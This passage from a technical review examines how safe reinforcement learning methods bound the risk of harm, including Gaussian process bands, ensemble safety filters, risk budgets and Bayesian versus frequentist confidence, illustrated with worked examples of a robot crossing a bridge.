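The multiplier β grows with B, so a designer who underestimates the complexity gets a band that is too narrow. The Gaussian process does not justify a particular B either. With this kernel, a function drawn at random from the process has an infinite norm with probability 1, which violates the assumption behind the confidence bound.

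### Predicting several steps ahead

If the robot's current position is known, a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for its next position. That uncertain position is the input to the following prediction, and a nonlinear function of a normal variable is not normal. Polymenakos and colleagues build on PILCO, an earlier learning algorithm that approximates the result by moment matching. PILCO calculates the mean and variance of the next state, which have exact formulas for this kernel and a normal input, and then continues with a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

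A matched normal distribution can have the right mean and variance but a badly wrong shape. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of sliding one metre on ice and otherwise stays put. Its position then has a mean of 2 cm and a standard deviation of 14 cm. If the drop is 80 cm away, the matched normal distribution gives a risk of about one in 80 million, when the true risk is 2%. Cantelli's inequality, applied to the same mean and variance, gives a valid bound of 3.1%. This bound becomes less reliable after further steps, because the mean and variance are then computed by treating a non-normal input as normal.

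Moment matching can also overestimate the risk. A robot at the top of an arched bridge might roll one metre left or one metre right. The matched normal distribution puts about 20% of its probability within 25 cm of the centre, where the robot never ends up.

The calculation also wrongly treats the errors at different steps as independent, which amounts to resampling f at every step. Suppose the robot drifts by the same unknown amount at each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. After ten steps, the total drift has a standard deviation of 10 cm, but ten independent drifts would give only 3.2 cm. With a drop 15 cm to one side, the risk that the robot is past the edge after ten steps is 6.7%, but the calculation gives about one in a million.

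The error in the shape can, in principle, be bounded. Let ε be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the normal distribution and the one it replaces give to the same event. Passing two distributions through the same model never increases the largest difference between them, so after t steps the accumulated error is at most t × ε. If ε is 0.1% and the calculated risk at step 20 is 1%, the risk under the model is at most 3%. The bound does not account for errors in the model itself or correct for drifts that persist from step to step.

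### Checking a policy before each trial

Polymenakos and colleagues use these predictions to decide whether to try out a policy at all. They calculate the probability qₜ that the state is safe at each step t, and multiply:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

In their tests, a policy has to reach a Q of more than 90%.

Multiplying treats the steps as independent, which can overstate the risk. If a parked car has a 5% chance of being in the danger zone for all ten steps, the total risk is 5%, but multiplying gives 40%. Multiplying can also understate the risk, but only slightly when Q is at least 90%. The total risk is never more than the sum of the risks at each step, and that sum is then at most −ln 0.9, or 10.5%. The shape of the distributions and the persistent errors in f are therefore more worrying than the multiplication.

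The algorithm searches for the policy that maximises expected reward + ξ × Q, where ξ is the weight on safety. If the best policy fails the check, the algorithm raises ξ and searches again. If the policy passes by a wide margin, the algorithm lowers ξ before the next search. After each trial, it adds the new data to the Gaussian process.

In the main test, two cars approach a junction, and the agent controls one of them by accelerating or braking. The test used 48 training runs with at most 15 trials each. The comparison method penalises danger with a fixed weight and runs every policy it finds.

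| Method | Trials | Collisions | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adjustable weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7% |
| No check, weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% |
| No check, weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| No check, weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% |

The check kept collisions below the permitted 10% and didn't require finding a good weight first. But the best fixed weight, used without the check, had a slightly lower collision rate. In another comparison, of four ways to include safety in the search, between 1.9% and 3.7% of trials ended in a collision, though two of the four failed to find an acceptable policy in several training runs.

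These rates are consistent with the 10% limit, but like the failure counts on the bridge, they do not show how accurate the predicted risks were. The algorithm guarantees only that every policy it tries is safe according to its current model.

### Enclosing every plausible path

An alternative to following a distribution is to follow a set that contains every path consistent with the error band. Let w be the largest possible distance between the true and the predicted position, and e the half-width of the band along the predicted path. Let L be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two positions. Then, leaving noise aside,

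w after the next step ≤ L × w + e.

The first term covers the error the robot already has, and the second covers the new error in f. With e at 1 cm, the half-width of the enclosure grows as follows:

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

The enclosure is valid whenever the band is valid. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it allows for errors in the same direction at every step. However, it can be so large that every long plan looks dangerous. Steering that corrects deviations can help by bringing L below 1. Normal noise has no upper limit, so the planner also has to cut it off at some value and accept a small probability of failure at each step.

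A planner can keep the enclosure small by looking only a few steps ahead, as long as it always has a safe way to continue from there. Wendl and colleagues list a 2018 method by Koller and colleagues among several that rely on such a backup policy. For discrete environments, they list work by Turchetta and colleagues (2016) and by Moldovan and Abbeel. They consider methods of this kind safe but hard to compute when there are many state variables.

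### Switching to a cautious policy in time

Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, avoids enclosures. It starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every function in the initial band. A designer might train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the algorithm estimates the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches a budget d, the algorithm switches to the cautious policy.

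The estimate has to be pessimistic, but searching the band for the worst function is too hard. SOOPER simulates the mean prediction instead and adds a penalty of λ × σ(s, a) to the cost of every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is an upper bound on the expected cost if

λ = c × (γ / (1 − γ)) × (1 + √D) × β / σ₀,

where D is the number of state variables, γ is the discount factor, and c is the larger of the highest cost per step and the limit on the kernel. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode.

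This differs from a limit on the probability of harm, because discounting gives later harm less weight. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99. A fall at step 100 then adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.05 would permit a 14% chance of falling at that step.

The penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and c = 1, σ(s, a) must be below about 1/60,000 of the noise for the penalties to add up to less than 1, the cost of one certain fall. If the uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, that takes billions of observations. The theorem shows that the design is sound in principle, but with penalties this large a real robot would rarely leave its cautious policy.

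In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the disagreement among them as σ, so the theorem no longer applies. They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. It stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in all five, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. On a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and again kept to the budget, in each case averaged over five training runs. Because the reported costs are averages, they do not show how many individual runs ended in a collision.

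### Neural networks as approximate beliefs

Gaussian process calculations involve inverting a matrix with one row for every observation, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of observations. Neural networks handle millions of observations and many state variables more easily, but a single trained network doesn't show how uncertain the agent should be.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Bayes' rule defines the posterior, and each draw from it is a complete model of the environment. No one can calculate the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it, for example with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

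Given such a distribution, one can certify a lower bound on the probability that the agent stays safe. Suppose a network has one uncertain weight w and multiplies the robot's distance from the centre of the bridge by w at each step. The posterior for w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The robot starts 1 m from the centre, and the edge is at 1.5 m. For every w between 0.8 and 1.2, the robot is between 0.64 m and 1.44 m from the centre after two steps, so it is safe. The posterior probability that w is in this range is 95.4%, so the probability of safety is at least 95.4%, and its exact value is 98.8%.

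If the robot also reaches a target region for every weight in the range, the same 95.4% is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. For a larger network, the same calculation passes intervals through each layer, which makes the bound looser.

The certificate is only as reliable as the posterior used to compute it. If the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability of safety would be 87%, and the certified lower bound of 95.4% would be too high even though every step of the calculation was correct.

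An ensemble is a simpler substitute. The designer trains several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, and uses the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and often disagree elsewhere. Disagreement isn't guaranteed, however, because networks with the same design and data can extend a pattern in the same wrong way. For example, if all the data come from a dry bridge, the networks may all predict good grip on ice.

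Even seven draws from the exact posterior would be too few for rare hazards. A hazard with a posterior probability of 5% has a 70% chance of appearing in none of the seven models. The spread of the models' predictions is also only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation, with a typical error of about 29% when the predictions are normally distributed.

### Staying where the networks agree

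*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains an ensemble of seven networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The "certain set" contains the combinations of state and action for which this uncertainty is below a cut-off. An action filter learns, entirely in simulation, to avoid both failures and leaving the certain set. If the agent proposes an action that the filter rules out, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. Data from the real environment enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

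The filter learns from a reward of 1 for each step inside the safe and certain region and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. Eisele and colleagues prove that its expected total reward V gives a lower bound on the average time to failure:

average time to failure ≥ ln[(1 − (1 − γ)V) / 2] / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99 and V = 90, this is about 298 steps. A long average does not rule out an early failure, because a filter that fails immediately 5% of the time and otherwise never fails also has a V of 90. But the same quantity gives a bound on the m-step risk. The average of γ to the power of the failure time equals (1 − (1 − γ)V) / 2, so by Markov's inequality,

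probability of failure within m steps ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)V) / (2γᵐ).

For ten steps and V = 90, that is 5.5%. Both bounds apply to the learned model and need the exact value of V, which the filter only estimates. Eisele and colleagues do not prove that the agent is safe in the real environment. They note that safety carries over only as far as the model is accurate inside the certain set.

They checked this accuracy for a cart balancing a pole. In two slices through the state space, every combination they tested inside the certain set had a single-step prediction error below 0.01. This is encouraging for a problem with four state variables, but the check did not cover the rest of that space or the second task, a walking robot with 17 state variables.

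In the cart task, the agent had to reach a goal near the end of the track without dropping the pole or running off the track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. On the walking task, it earned about as much reward as the best of the other safe methods.

The failure counts exclude the data the method needs before it starts. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot without any safety constraints. They gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting their failures, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But on a physical robot, this initial phase could be the most dangerous part of learning, unless suitable records already existed.

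### Known equations with unknown parameters

*Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the designer knows the equations of motion except for a few parameters. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The paper's controller uses particle filtering, which represents the posterior as a set of weighted samples, and constructs a credible interval for the unknown parameters. It then chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over that interval, where the cost is averaged over the noise.

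They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true parameters if the prior gives them positive probability and the system keeps visiting situations that reveal differences between the candidates. The controller then eventually steers the system to its target. The proof assumes that a feasible plan always exists, that the samples represent the posterior accurately, and that the interval always contains the true parameters.

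The last assumption is strong because the set of plausible parameters can only shrink. A new interval replaces the old set only if the interval lies inside that set. So if a 90% interval excludes the true parameters once, the set never includes them again. The theorem also concerns only where the system ends up, so it does not bound the probability of harm along the way.

In 50 simulated trials, the controller had to swing up a pole of unknown mass and length, using 1,000 samples and planning a quarter of a second ahead. It achieved the best objective value of four controllers and violated the limit on the pole's angle less often than the two that did not plan for a worst case. The fourth, which guarded against a fixed range of parameters, had the fewest violations but followed the target worst.

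The violation counts are weak evidence about safety here. The limit was the upright position, which was also the target, so any overshoot counted as a violation. A controller that seldom got the pole upright had few chances to overshoot. Li and colleagues leave a formal treatment of constraints to future work.

### Adding the errors of the posterior to the bound

None of these methods adds the error of the approximate posterior to its risk estimate. Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Informed Hybrid Control with Almost-Sure Target-Set Convergence*, show how to do so for the average of any bounded quantity. For a probability of harm, which lies between 0 and 1, their upper bound becomes

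average over n samples + √(ln(M × n × (n + 1) / δ) / (2n)) + η.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers the sampling error. M is the number of actions compared, and the factor n(n + 1) keeps the bound valid even if the agent uses the results so far to decide when to stop sampling. The last term, η, is an upper bound on the difference between the approximate and exact posterior probabilities of any event.

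With five actions and δ at 5%, the sampling term is 9.6 percentage points for 1,000 samples, 3.4 for 10,000 and 0.4 for a million. More computing power reduces this term but not η. If η is 2%, no number of samples can show that the risk is below 2%. With the same η, a credible bound that holds with 95% probability under the approximate posterior holds with at least 93% probability under the exact one.

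Enwerem and colleagues assume that η is known. No practical general method exists for calculating it for an ensemble or a large Bayesian neural network, so the formula mainly shows what the other methods leave out.

The controller uses the bound to reach a target rather than to avoid harm. It measures its distance from the target with a progress function and requires this distance to fall by a certain fraction on average at each decision, with a limited budget for exceptions. The system provably reaches the target in the long run with probability 1 if its predictions are correct and a permitted action always exists.

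The budget allows actions that are useful mainly because the agent learns from them. In one test, the agent does not know whether pushing an object moves it towards the target or away from it. A controller that looks one step ahead does nothing, uses up most of its budget and then has no permitted action left. A controller that looks two steps ahead gives the object a small test push, learns the direction and gets the object close to the target within 11 decisions.

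In the other test, a simulated two-armed robot fits one part into another without knowing the friction. With high friction, it completes the task. With low friction, the controller that updates its belief finds no action that meets the condition, so it stops. A version that does not update its prior continues and breaks the condition. Both tests involve only two hypotheses, and the controller calculates averages over them exactly, so neither tests the bound for sampled or approximate posteriors.

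## From the risk of one action to the risk of a whole run

Most of the filters so far check one action at a time, and a limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. In the exploding bandit, 25 steps with a 10% risk each gave a 93% chance of an explosion. With an independent risk of only 1% per step, the shortest bridge crossing, at 22 steps, would end in a fall 20% of the time, and a full 400-step episode would end in one 98% of the time.

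### Adding up the steps

Two formulas connect the risk of a step to the risk of a run. If rₜ is the probability of harm at step t, the union bound is

risk of the run ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The sum counts a run once for every step at which harm occurs, so it can't be smaller than the share of runs with any harm. This holds no matter how the steps depend on each other. If rₜ counts only the first harm in a run, the sum equals that share.

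For the product formula, let qₜ be the probability of harm at step t given that the agent has come through all earlier steps. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives

risk of the run = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_T).

If a filter keeps the risk of each step below r whatever has happened before, the risk of a run of T steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ. When Tr is small, this is close to the union bound, which is Tr. To keep the total risk of 400 steps below 5%, the union bound allows a risk of 0.0125% per step, and the first formula allows 0.0128%.

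### Errors that repeat

Each risk in the product formula must be conditional on the agent's survival so far, which matters when the agent is uncertain about its environment. Suppose the chance of a slip over the edge is the same unknown number at every step, and the robot's belief about it is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. Using 1% for all 400 steps gives a risk of 98% for the run. But each safe step lowers the mean, from 1/100 to 1/101 and so on. With these updated values the product is 99/499, so the risk of the run under the robot's belief is 80%.

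The robot can be 95% sure that its slip rate is at most 3%. If the true rate is 5%, that bound is too low every time the robot takes the action, rather than on one step in twenty, so the error doesn't average out over a long run. If a fall ends the run, the robot has recorded only safe steps until then, so its estimate of the slip rate is lowest just before the fall.

A filter also tends to let through actions whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose ten actions are all too dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance that unlucky data push its bound below the threshold. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and the agent may then take that action at every opportunity. Repeating an action does not change this probability as long as its bound stays the same. If the agent recalculates the bound after every observation, each new value is another chance of error, unless the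 bound holds at all times at once, as the one from the plausible set of theories does.

### Traps beyond the horizon

An m-step risk can also miss harm that is already unavoidable. Imagine an icy slope two squares long, with a drop at the bottom. Once the robot is on the ice, it slides down one square per step whatever it does. The robot knows all of this, so it has no uncertainty about the probabilities.

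| Situation | Two-step risk | Three-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping from firm ground onto the ice | 0% | 100% |
| Any action on the first ice square | 100% | 100% |

With a horizon of two steps, the filter approves the step onto the ice, and the bound of 0% is correct because the robot is still on the slope after two steps. On the next step no action passes the filter, and the fallback chooses among actions that all end in the drop. A horizon of three steps prevents this, but it would fail in the same way on a slope of three squares. In the tests by Brorholt and colleagues, the dangerous road was a longer trap of this kind, and the agent took it with every horizon up to 75 steps.

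Even with an unlimited horizon, a filter's threshold doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose a path crosses three gaps, and at each one the robot can jump, with a 4% chance of falling, or take a safe detour. A filter with a 5% threshold allows the first jump because its calculation has the robot taking the detours later. The same happens at the second gap. A robot that jumps all three gaps has an 11.5% chance of falling. Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. accept this limitation in their filters to keep the calculation tractable.

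### Sharing out a limit in advance

The simplest way to bound the risk of a whole run is to give each step a share of the total acceptable risk, ε. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. At step t, the agent may take an action if the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits add up to at most ε.

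The theorem states that the run's risk is then at most ε, provided that the backup policy's own risk from the starting state is below ε. This condition seems too weak. Let ε be 10%, split equally over two steps, so the filter only allows actions with a risk below 5%. Suppose every action in the first state has a 9% risk, including the backup's. The filter blocks them all, so the backup policy acts, with a 9% risk. In the second state, the agent may choose an action with a 4% risk. The total risk is 9% + 91% × 4%, or about 12.6%, which exceeds ε.

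The risk of harm over a whole run is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the per-step limits εₜ. The proof tracks the risk of harm if the backup policy took over from the current state, counting it as 100% once harm has occurred. A backup step leaves the average of this risk unchanged, and after an allowed step the average is at most εₜ. The average therefore rises by at most εₜ at each step, and by at most the sum of the limits over the run.

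Equal shares make the filter very strict in long runs. For runs with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest limits that shrink like 1/t², which give the first step 61% of the total and the hundredth 0.006%. Small shares also require a lot of data when the agent must learn the transition probabilities. The number of visits their theorem requires for each state and action grows with the square of 1/εₜ, where εₜ is the limit for step t, so splitting a limit equally over 400 steps multiplies the required visits by 160,000.

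The method also depends on a horizon long enough to reveal every action that is too dangerous. Goodall and Belardinelli state this assumption explicitly and give the example of a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and will hit it within a bounded time. On the icy slope, a horizon of three steps would be enough.

### A budget that travels with the agent

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent decide during the run how to use its risk allowance. A monitor tracks a violation budget y, the probability of harm that is still acceptable from the current point on. The budget starts at B, the limit for the whole run.

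Each state s also has a minimum budget b(s). This is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s if the agent acts as safely as possible and an adversary chooses the worst plausible transition probabilities. It is 100% for both unsafe states and the icy slope, so the filter treats entering the slope as seriously as entering an unsafe state.

Along with an action a, the agent proposes a budget v(s′) for every possible next state. Each must be at least b(s′) and at most 100%. The filter allows the proposal if

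the maximum over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [the sum over s′ of p(s′) × v(s′)] ≤ y,

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible rows for that action. In other words, the worst-case average of the next budget must fit within the current one.

Suppose B is 10%. The robot wants to take an action that makes it fall with a probability between 1% and 4% and otherwise leads to a second square, whose minimum budget is 2%. A fall uses a budget of 100%, so the budget v for the second square must satisfy

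4% × 100% + 96% × v ≤ 10%,

which gives v ≤ 6.25%. This is above the minimum of 2%, so the filter allows the action, and the robot arrives with a budget of 6.25%.

The robot now considers a shortcut with a fall probability of up to 5%, leading to a third square where it will need a risk budget of 2%. The shortcut requires 5% + 95% × 2%, or 6.9%, so the filter blocks it. A slower path to the same square, with a fall probability of up to 3%, requires only 4.9%, so the robot can take it and have 3.35% left when it arrives. A filter with a fixed threshold of 10% and no memory would have allowed the shortcut, because 6.9% is below the threshold. The whole run would then have required a starting budget of at least 4% + 96% × 6.9%, or 10.6%.

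The agent may also randomise between actions. If stepping back from the second square requires a budget of 2%, the robot can take the shortcut with probability 87% and step back otherwise, since the average requirement is then 6.25%. A budget can also grow when some outcomes need less of it than others. If the robot is equally likely to reach the goal, where it needs no budget, or another square, it can assign twice its current budget to the other square.

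### Soundness and optimality

The soundness theorem guarantees that any policy that follows the rule has a probability of harm of at most B over the whole run, however long it is and whatever the adversary does. Under the rule, the budget never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale, like the inverse weight of the true theory. The budget is 100% in every run that has ended in harm, and it is never negative in the others. If more than a share B of the runs had ended in harm by some step, the average budget would exceed B, which is impossible.

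The theorem also guarantees that the agent always has a permitted action, provided the starting state's minimum budget is at most B. Otherwise the filter can't be built. When the current budget is at least b(s), the safest action passes if the agent assigns each possible next state its minimum budget. The safest action is therefore always within the budget, whereas the filters in earlier sections did not bound the risk of their fallback actions.

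The optimality theorem concerns the opposite error, blocking too much. If the minimum budgets are exact, the filter excludes no policy that keeps the worst-case risk within B. If they are too high by up to g, the agent may lose reward, but no more than

2 × (largest possible total reward) × g / (g + B − b(start)).

If g is 0.1%, B is 10% and the starting minimum is 5%, the fraction is about 2%. The theorem describes which policies the filter permits, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find the best one.

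The guarantee covers rules about the order of events as well as lists of unsafe states. For example, a rule might require an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic and convert each into a small automaton, and the monitor keeps the automaton's current state in its memory.

### Carrying the guarantee to an unknown environment

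Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the set of plausible rows by sampling every action in every state and calculating a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. With 95% confidence, the real environment is one of the adversary's options, so the limit B applies to it too.

This confidence covers every run and every policy under the filter, including the policies the agent tries while learning. The chance that a particular run ends in harm, counting both sources of failure, is at most B + 5%. But the 5% error is shared across runs, because an interval that misses the true value misses it in every run.

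If nobody knows which transitions are possible, samples alone can't rule out one that has never occurred. The designer then has to assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, the designer can rule out any others. On the bridge, with a minimum of 1%, this would take about 1,720 samples of an action, even if the action always led to the same square.

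As samples accumulate, the intervals narrow and the best permitted policy approaches the best safe policy for the true environment. Another theorem bounds the remaining loss if some policy stays below the limit by some margin.

The samples come from a simulator that can start in any state, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm during sampling. For a grid of 225 squares and five actions, taking 20,000 samples for each action in each state adds up to 22.5 million samples.

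*ProSh* (2025) works without the model and uses a learned estimate of each action's cost to decide how to allocate the budget. If the estimate is accurate to within ε, the agent exceeds its budget by at most a small amount, but it is difficult to know whether the estimate is that accurate.

### What happened with point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their filter on two versions of each of three tasks, with 95% confidence in the intervals.

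| Task | Required share of safe runs | States the filter tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Media buffer, limited use of the fast setting | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media buffer, random danger level | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | 50% | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and the medic rule | 99% | 4,950 |
| Pacman with one ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Pacman with slippery moves | 50% | 4,624 |

They compared it with two budget filters, one given the true probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. The frequency-based filter often earned a high reward, but with small and moderate samples its policies frequently fell short of the required share of safe runs. They attribute this to the filter ignoring uncertainty. The budget rule probably adds to the problem, because it lets the agent use the whole risk budget, which leaves no margin if the true risk is higher than estimated.

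The interval-based filters met the requirement whenever they could be built. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case. With more samples, the reward rose towards that of the fully informed filter.

The measured shares are rough because they come from only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 in each of three training runs. A policy that is safe 98% of the time would have a 40% chance of completing all 45 without a violation, so the test could easily miss a breach of the 99% requirement. The support for the limit therefore comes mainly from the theorem. In the second media task, the soundness theorem still applies, but the optimality theorem doesn't seem to. It requires that what the filter has tracked determine the full state, and the filter ignores the buffer, which changes at random.

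Goodall and Belardinelli compared their filter with an earlier budget filter on four tasks, giving both filters the true transition probabilities. Their filter scored higher on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. They attribute the difference to the earlier filter having to choose a budget for every next state, which makes learning harder. Each filter fell slightly short of the required share of safe runs on one task, by about as much as sampling error could explain. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplify the choice of budgets in their own tests by adding the same margin to every next state's minimum.

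### A limit for each episode

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from the agent's own episodes instead of a simulator. A policy is p-safe if the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is at most p. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses a complete policy that should meet this limit, and the agent follows it until the episode ends.

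The algorithm treats the policy as a set of expected visits, n(s, a), the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s before it first enters an unsafe state or the goal. It requires

the sum over s and a of n(s, a) × [κ̂(s, a) + 3 × ε̂(s, a)] ≤ p.

Here κ̂ is the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and ε̂ measures the width of the intervals around the estimated transition probabilities. If the sum used the true values and omitted the margin 3ε̂, it would equal the risk of the episode exactly, because it counts only the first entry into an unsafe state. The remaining problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

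Early on, the margin is usually too large for any policy to qualify, so the agent follows a baseline policy instead. For each state, the designer has to supply an action whose immediate risk is at most p/T, where T is the maximum episode length. By the union bound, an agent that always takes these actions has a total risk of at most p over an episode. The designer can skip any state they know can't lead directly to harm.

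The proof assumes that episodes have a maximum length T. Mazumdar and colleagues infer this from every episode eventually ending, but that isn't enough, because a robot that slips at random may take any number of steps to cross a bridge. To guarantee a maximum, the designer would have to stop episodes after a fixed time.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode meets the limit. Mazumdar and colleagues also bound the regret, the total extra cost over K episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. For the basic algorithm it grows no faster than

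[1 / (p − p₀)] × S × √(A × T³ × K),

apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and p₀ is the baseline policy's risk. The average extra cost per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The bound becomes very large if the baseline is barely within the limit.

The main algorithm adds an entropy term that favours spreading visits over several actions, especially uncertain ones. The solution of a linear program can jump from one extreme policy to another after a small change in the estimates. The entropy term makes the solution change gradually and removes the factor 1/(p − p₀) from the regret bound. Both algorithms use the same safety constraint.

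The simulation used an environment with five states and two actions, with p set to 50%, and the results were averaged over five runs. Both algorithms kept the risk of each episode below the limit, and the one with the entropy term had lower and steadier regret. The example is too small to show how much data a realistic problem would need.

The limit applies to each episode separately. The best permitted policy in the simulation enters the unsafe state in about half of all episodes, so it will almost certainly do so at least once in ten episodes. By the union bound, a total limit of 5% over 1,000 episodes would allow a risk of 0.005% per episode. If an episode could last 400 steps, then for every state next to danger, the designer would need to know an action with an immediate risk of at most one in eight million.

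## When the stated confidence is wrong

Each of these bounds comes with a confidence level, and "90% sure" can mean two things. A 90% credible bound means that, given the data the agent has collected, its posterior assigns 90% probability to environments whose risk is below the bound. A 90% confidence bound means that if many agents independently collected data in the same environment, at least 90% of them would calculate a bound above the true risk.

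Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, compare the two readings for satellite operators deciding whether to move a satellite out of another object's way. A 99% confidence region contains the object's true position in 99% of imagined repetitions, but does not give a probability for the current encounter. A credible region does, but requires choosing a prior. Carpenter and colleagues suggest calling the result a "credibility of collision" instead of a probability.

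Suppose a robot tries an action 20 times and calculates two 90% upper bounds on the chance of a slip, a credible bound using a Beta(1, 4) prior and a Clopper–Pearson confidence bound. The table shows how often each bound would fall below the true slip rate, for four values of that rate.

| True slip rate | Credible bound too low | Confidence bound too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0% |
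| 20% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

If the slip rates follow the prior, the credible bound is too low 10% of the time on average. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value. The bound fails often when a bridge's slip rate is 50% or more, but the prior gives such rates a probability of only 6%, so these failures hardly affect the average, even though they matter a great deal to a robot on such a bridge.

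### Choosing an action after seeing the data

Suppose an agent has ten actions. Each is either harmless or slips 20% of the time, independently and with equal prior probability. The agent tries each action ten times and picks one that never slipped. The posterior probability that this action is dangerous is 9.7%. Picking it for its clean record doesn't change that probability, because the posterior already accounts for the record and the other nine records contain no information about this action. If the prior is right, a credible bound remains valid even when the agent chooses an action after seeing the data.

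Now suppose that all ten actions are dangerous. There is then a 68% chance that at least one has a clean record. A confidence guarantee has to hold in this environment too, so the designer must correct for the number of actions compared, for example by dividing the allowed error probability among them. For an action with 20 clean trials, this raises the 90% Clopper–Pearson bound from 10.9% to 20.6%. The bound that Bengio and colleagues derive from the plausible theories already covers every action, so it needs no correction of this kind.

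The two results don't conflict, because the prior gives only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten actions are dangerous. But if nine in ten such actions are actually dangerous, an action with a clean record is dangerous 49% of the time instead of 9.7%.

### When the two readings agree

With enough data, the choice between the readings often stops mattering. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, as stated in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), applies to smooth models with finitely many parameters and a prior that rules out no value. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, one with the smallest error the data allow in the long run. The distribution's spread matches the sampling error of that estimate, so a 90% credible bound is also approximately a 90% confidence bound. For a true slip rate of 50%, the credible bound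 in the table is too low 25% of the time after 20 trials and 11% of the time after 2,000.

The review *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) gives the classical conditions, which include a correct model and many independent observations from the same distribution. Early exploration falls outside this case because the agent has little data, its earlier results influence which actions it tries next, and a normal distribution fits rare hazards badly. The same problems weaken the convergence theorem for ρ̄. With a slip rate of 1%, the robot has a 37% chance of not slipping at all in 100 steps.

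### A wrong prior

A complete prior contains infinitely many probability statements. Jewson (2026) argues in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that nobody can obtain them all from an expert in the time available, so analysts use a convenient approximation.

Suppose a designer gives the robot a Beta(1, 99) belief about its slip rate, which is actually 5%. The robot's 90% upper bound on that rate starts at 2.3%. If the robot slips on every twentieth step, the bound stays below 5% until about the 170th step. In the bridge test, the weak prior instead overestimated the risk, which made the robot safer.

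A vague prior can make an agent overconfident. The blog post *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) considers an estimate one standard error above zero, which chance alone could easily produce. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true value is above zero is 84%, or odds of about five to one. With the same prior, a robot whose sensor places it one standard error inside the edge of a bridge would assign an 84% probability to being on the safe side of that edge. An earlier post on the same blog, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), concludes that a more informative prior tends to give weaker and more plausible statements.

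The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, provided the prior didn't rule out the truth. Jewson warns that more data generally don't fix misspecification, where none of the hypotheses is true.

### A bridge learned only on dry days

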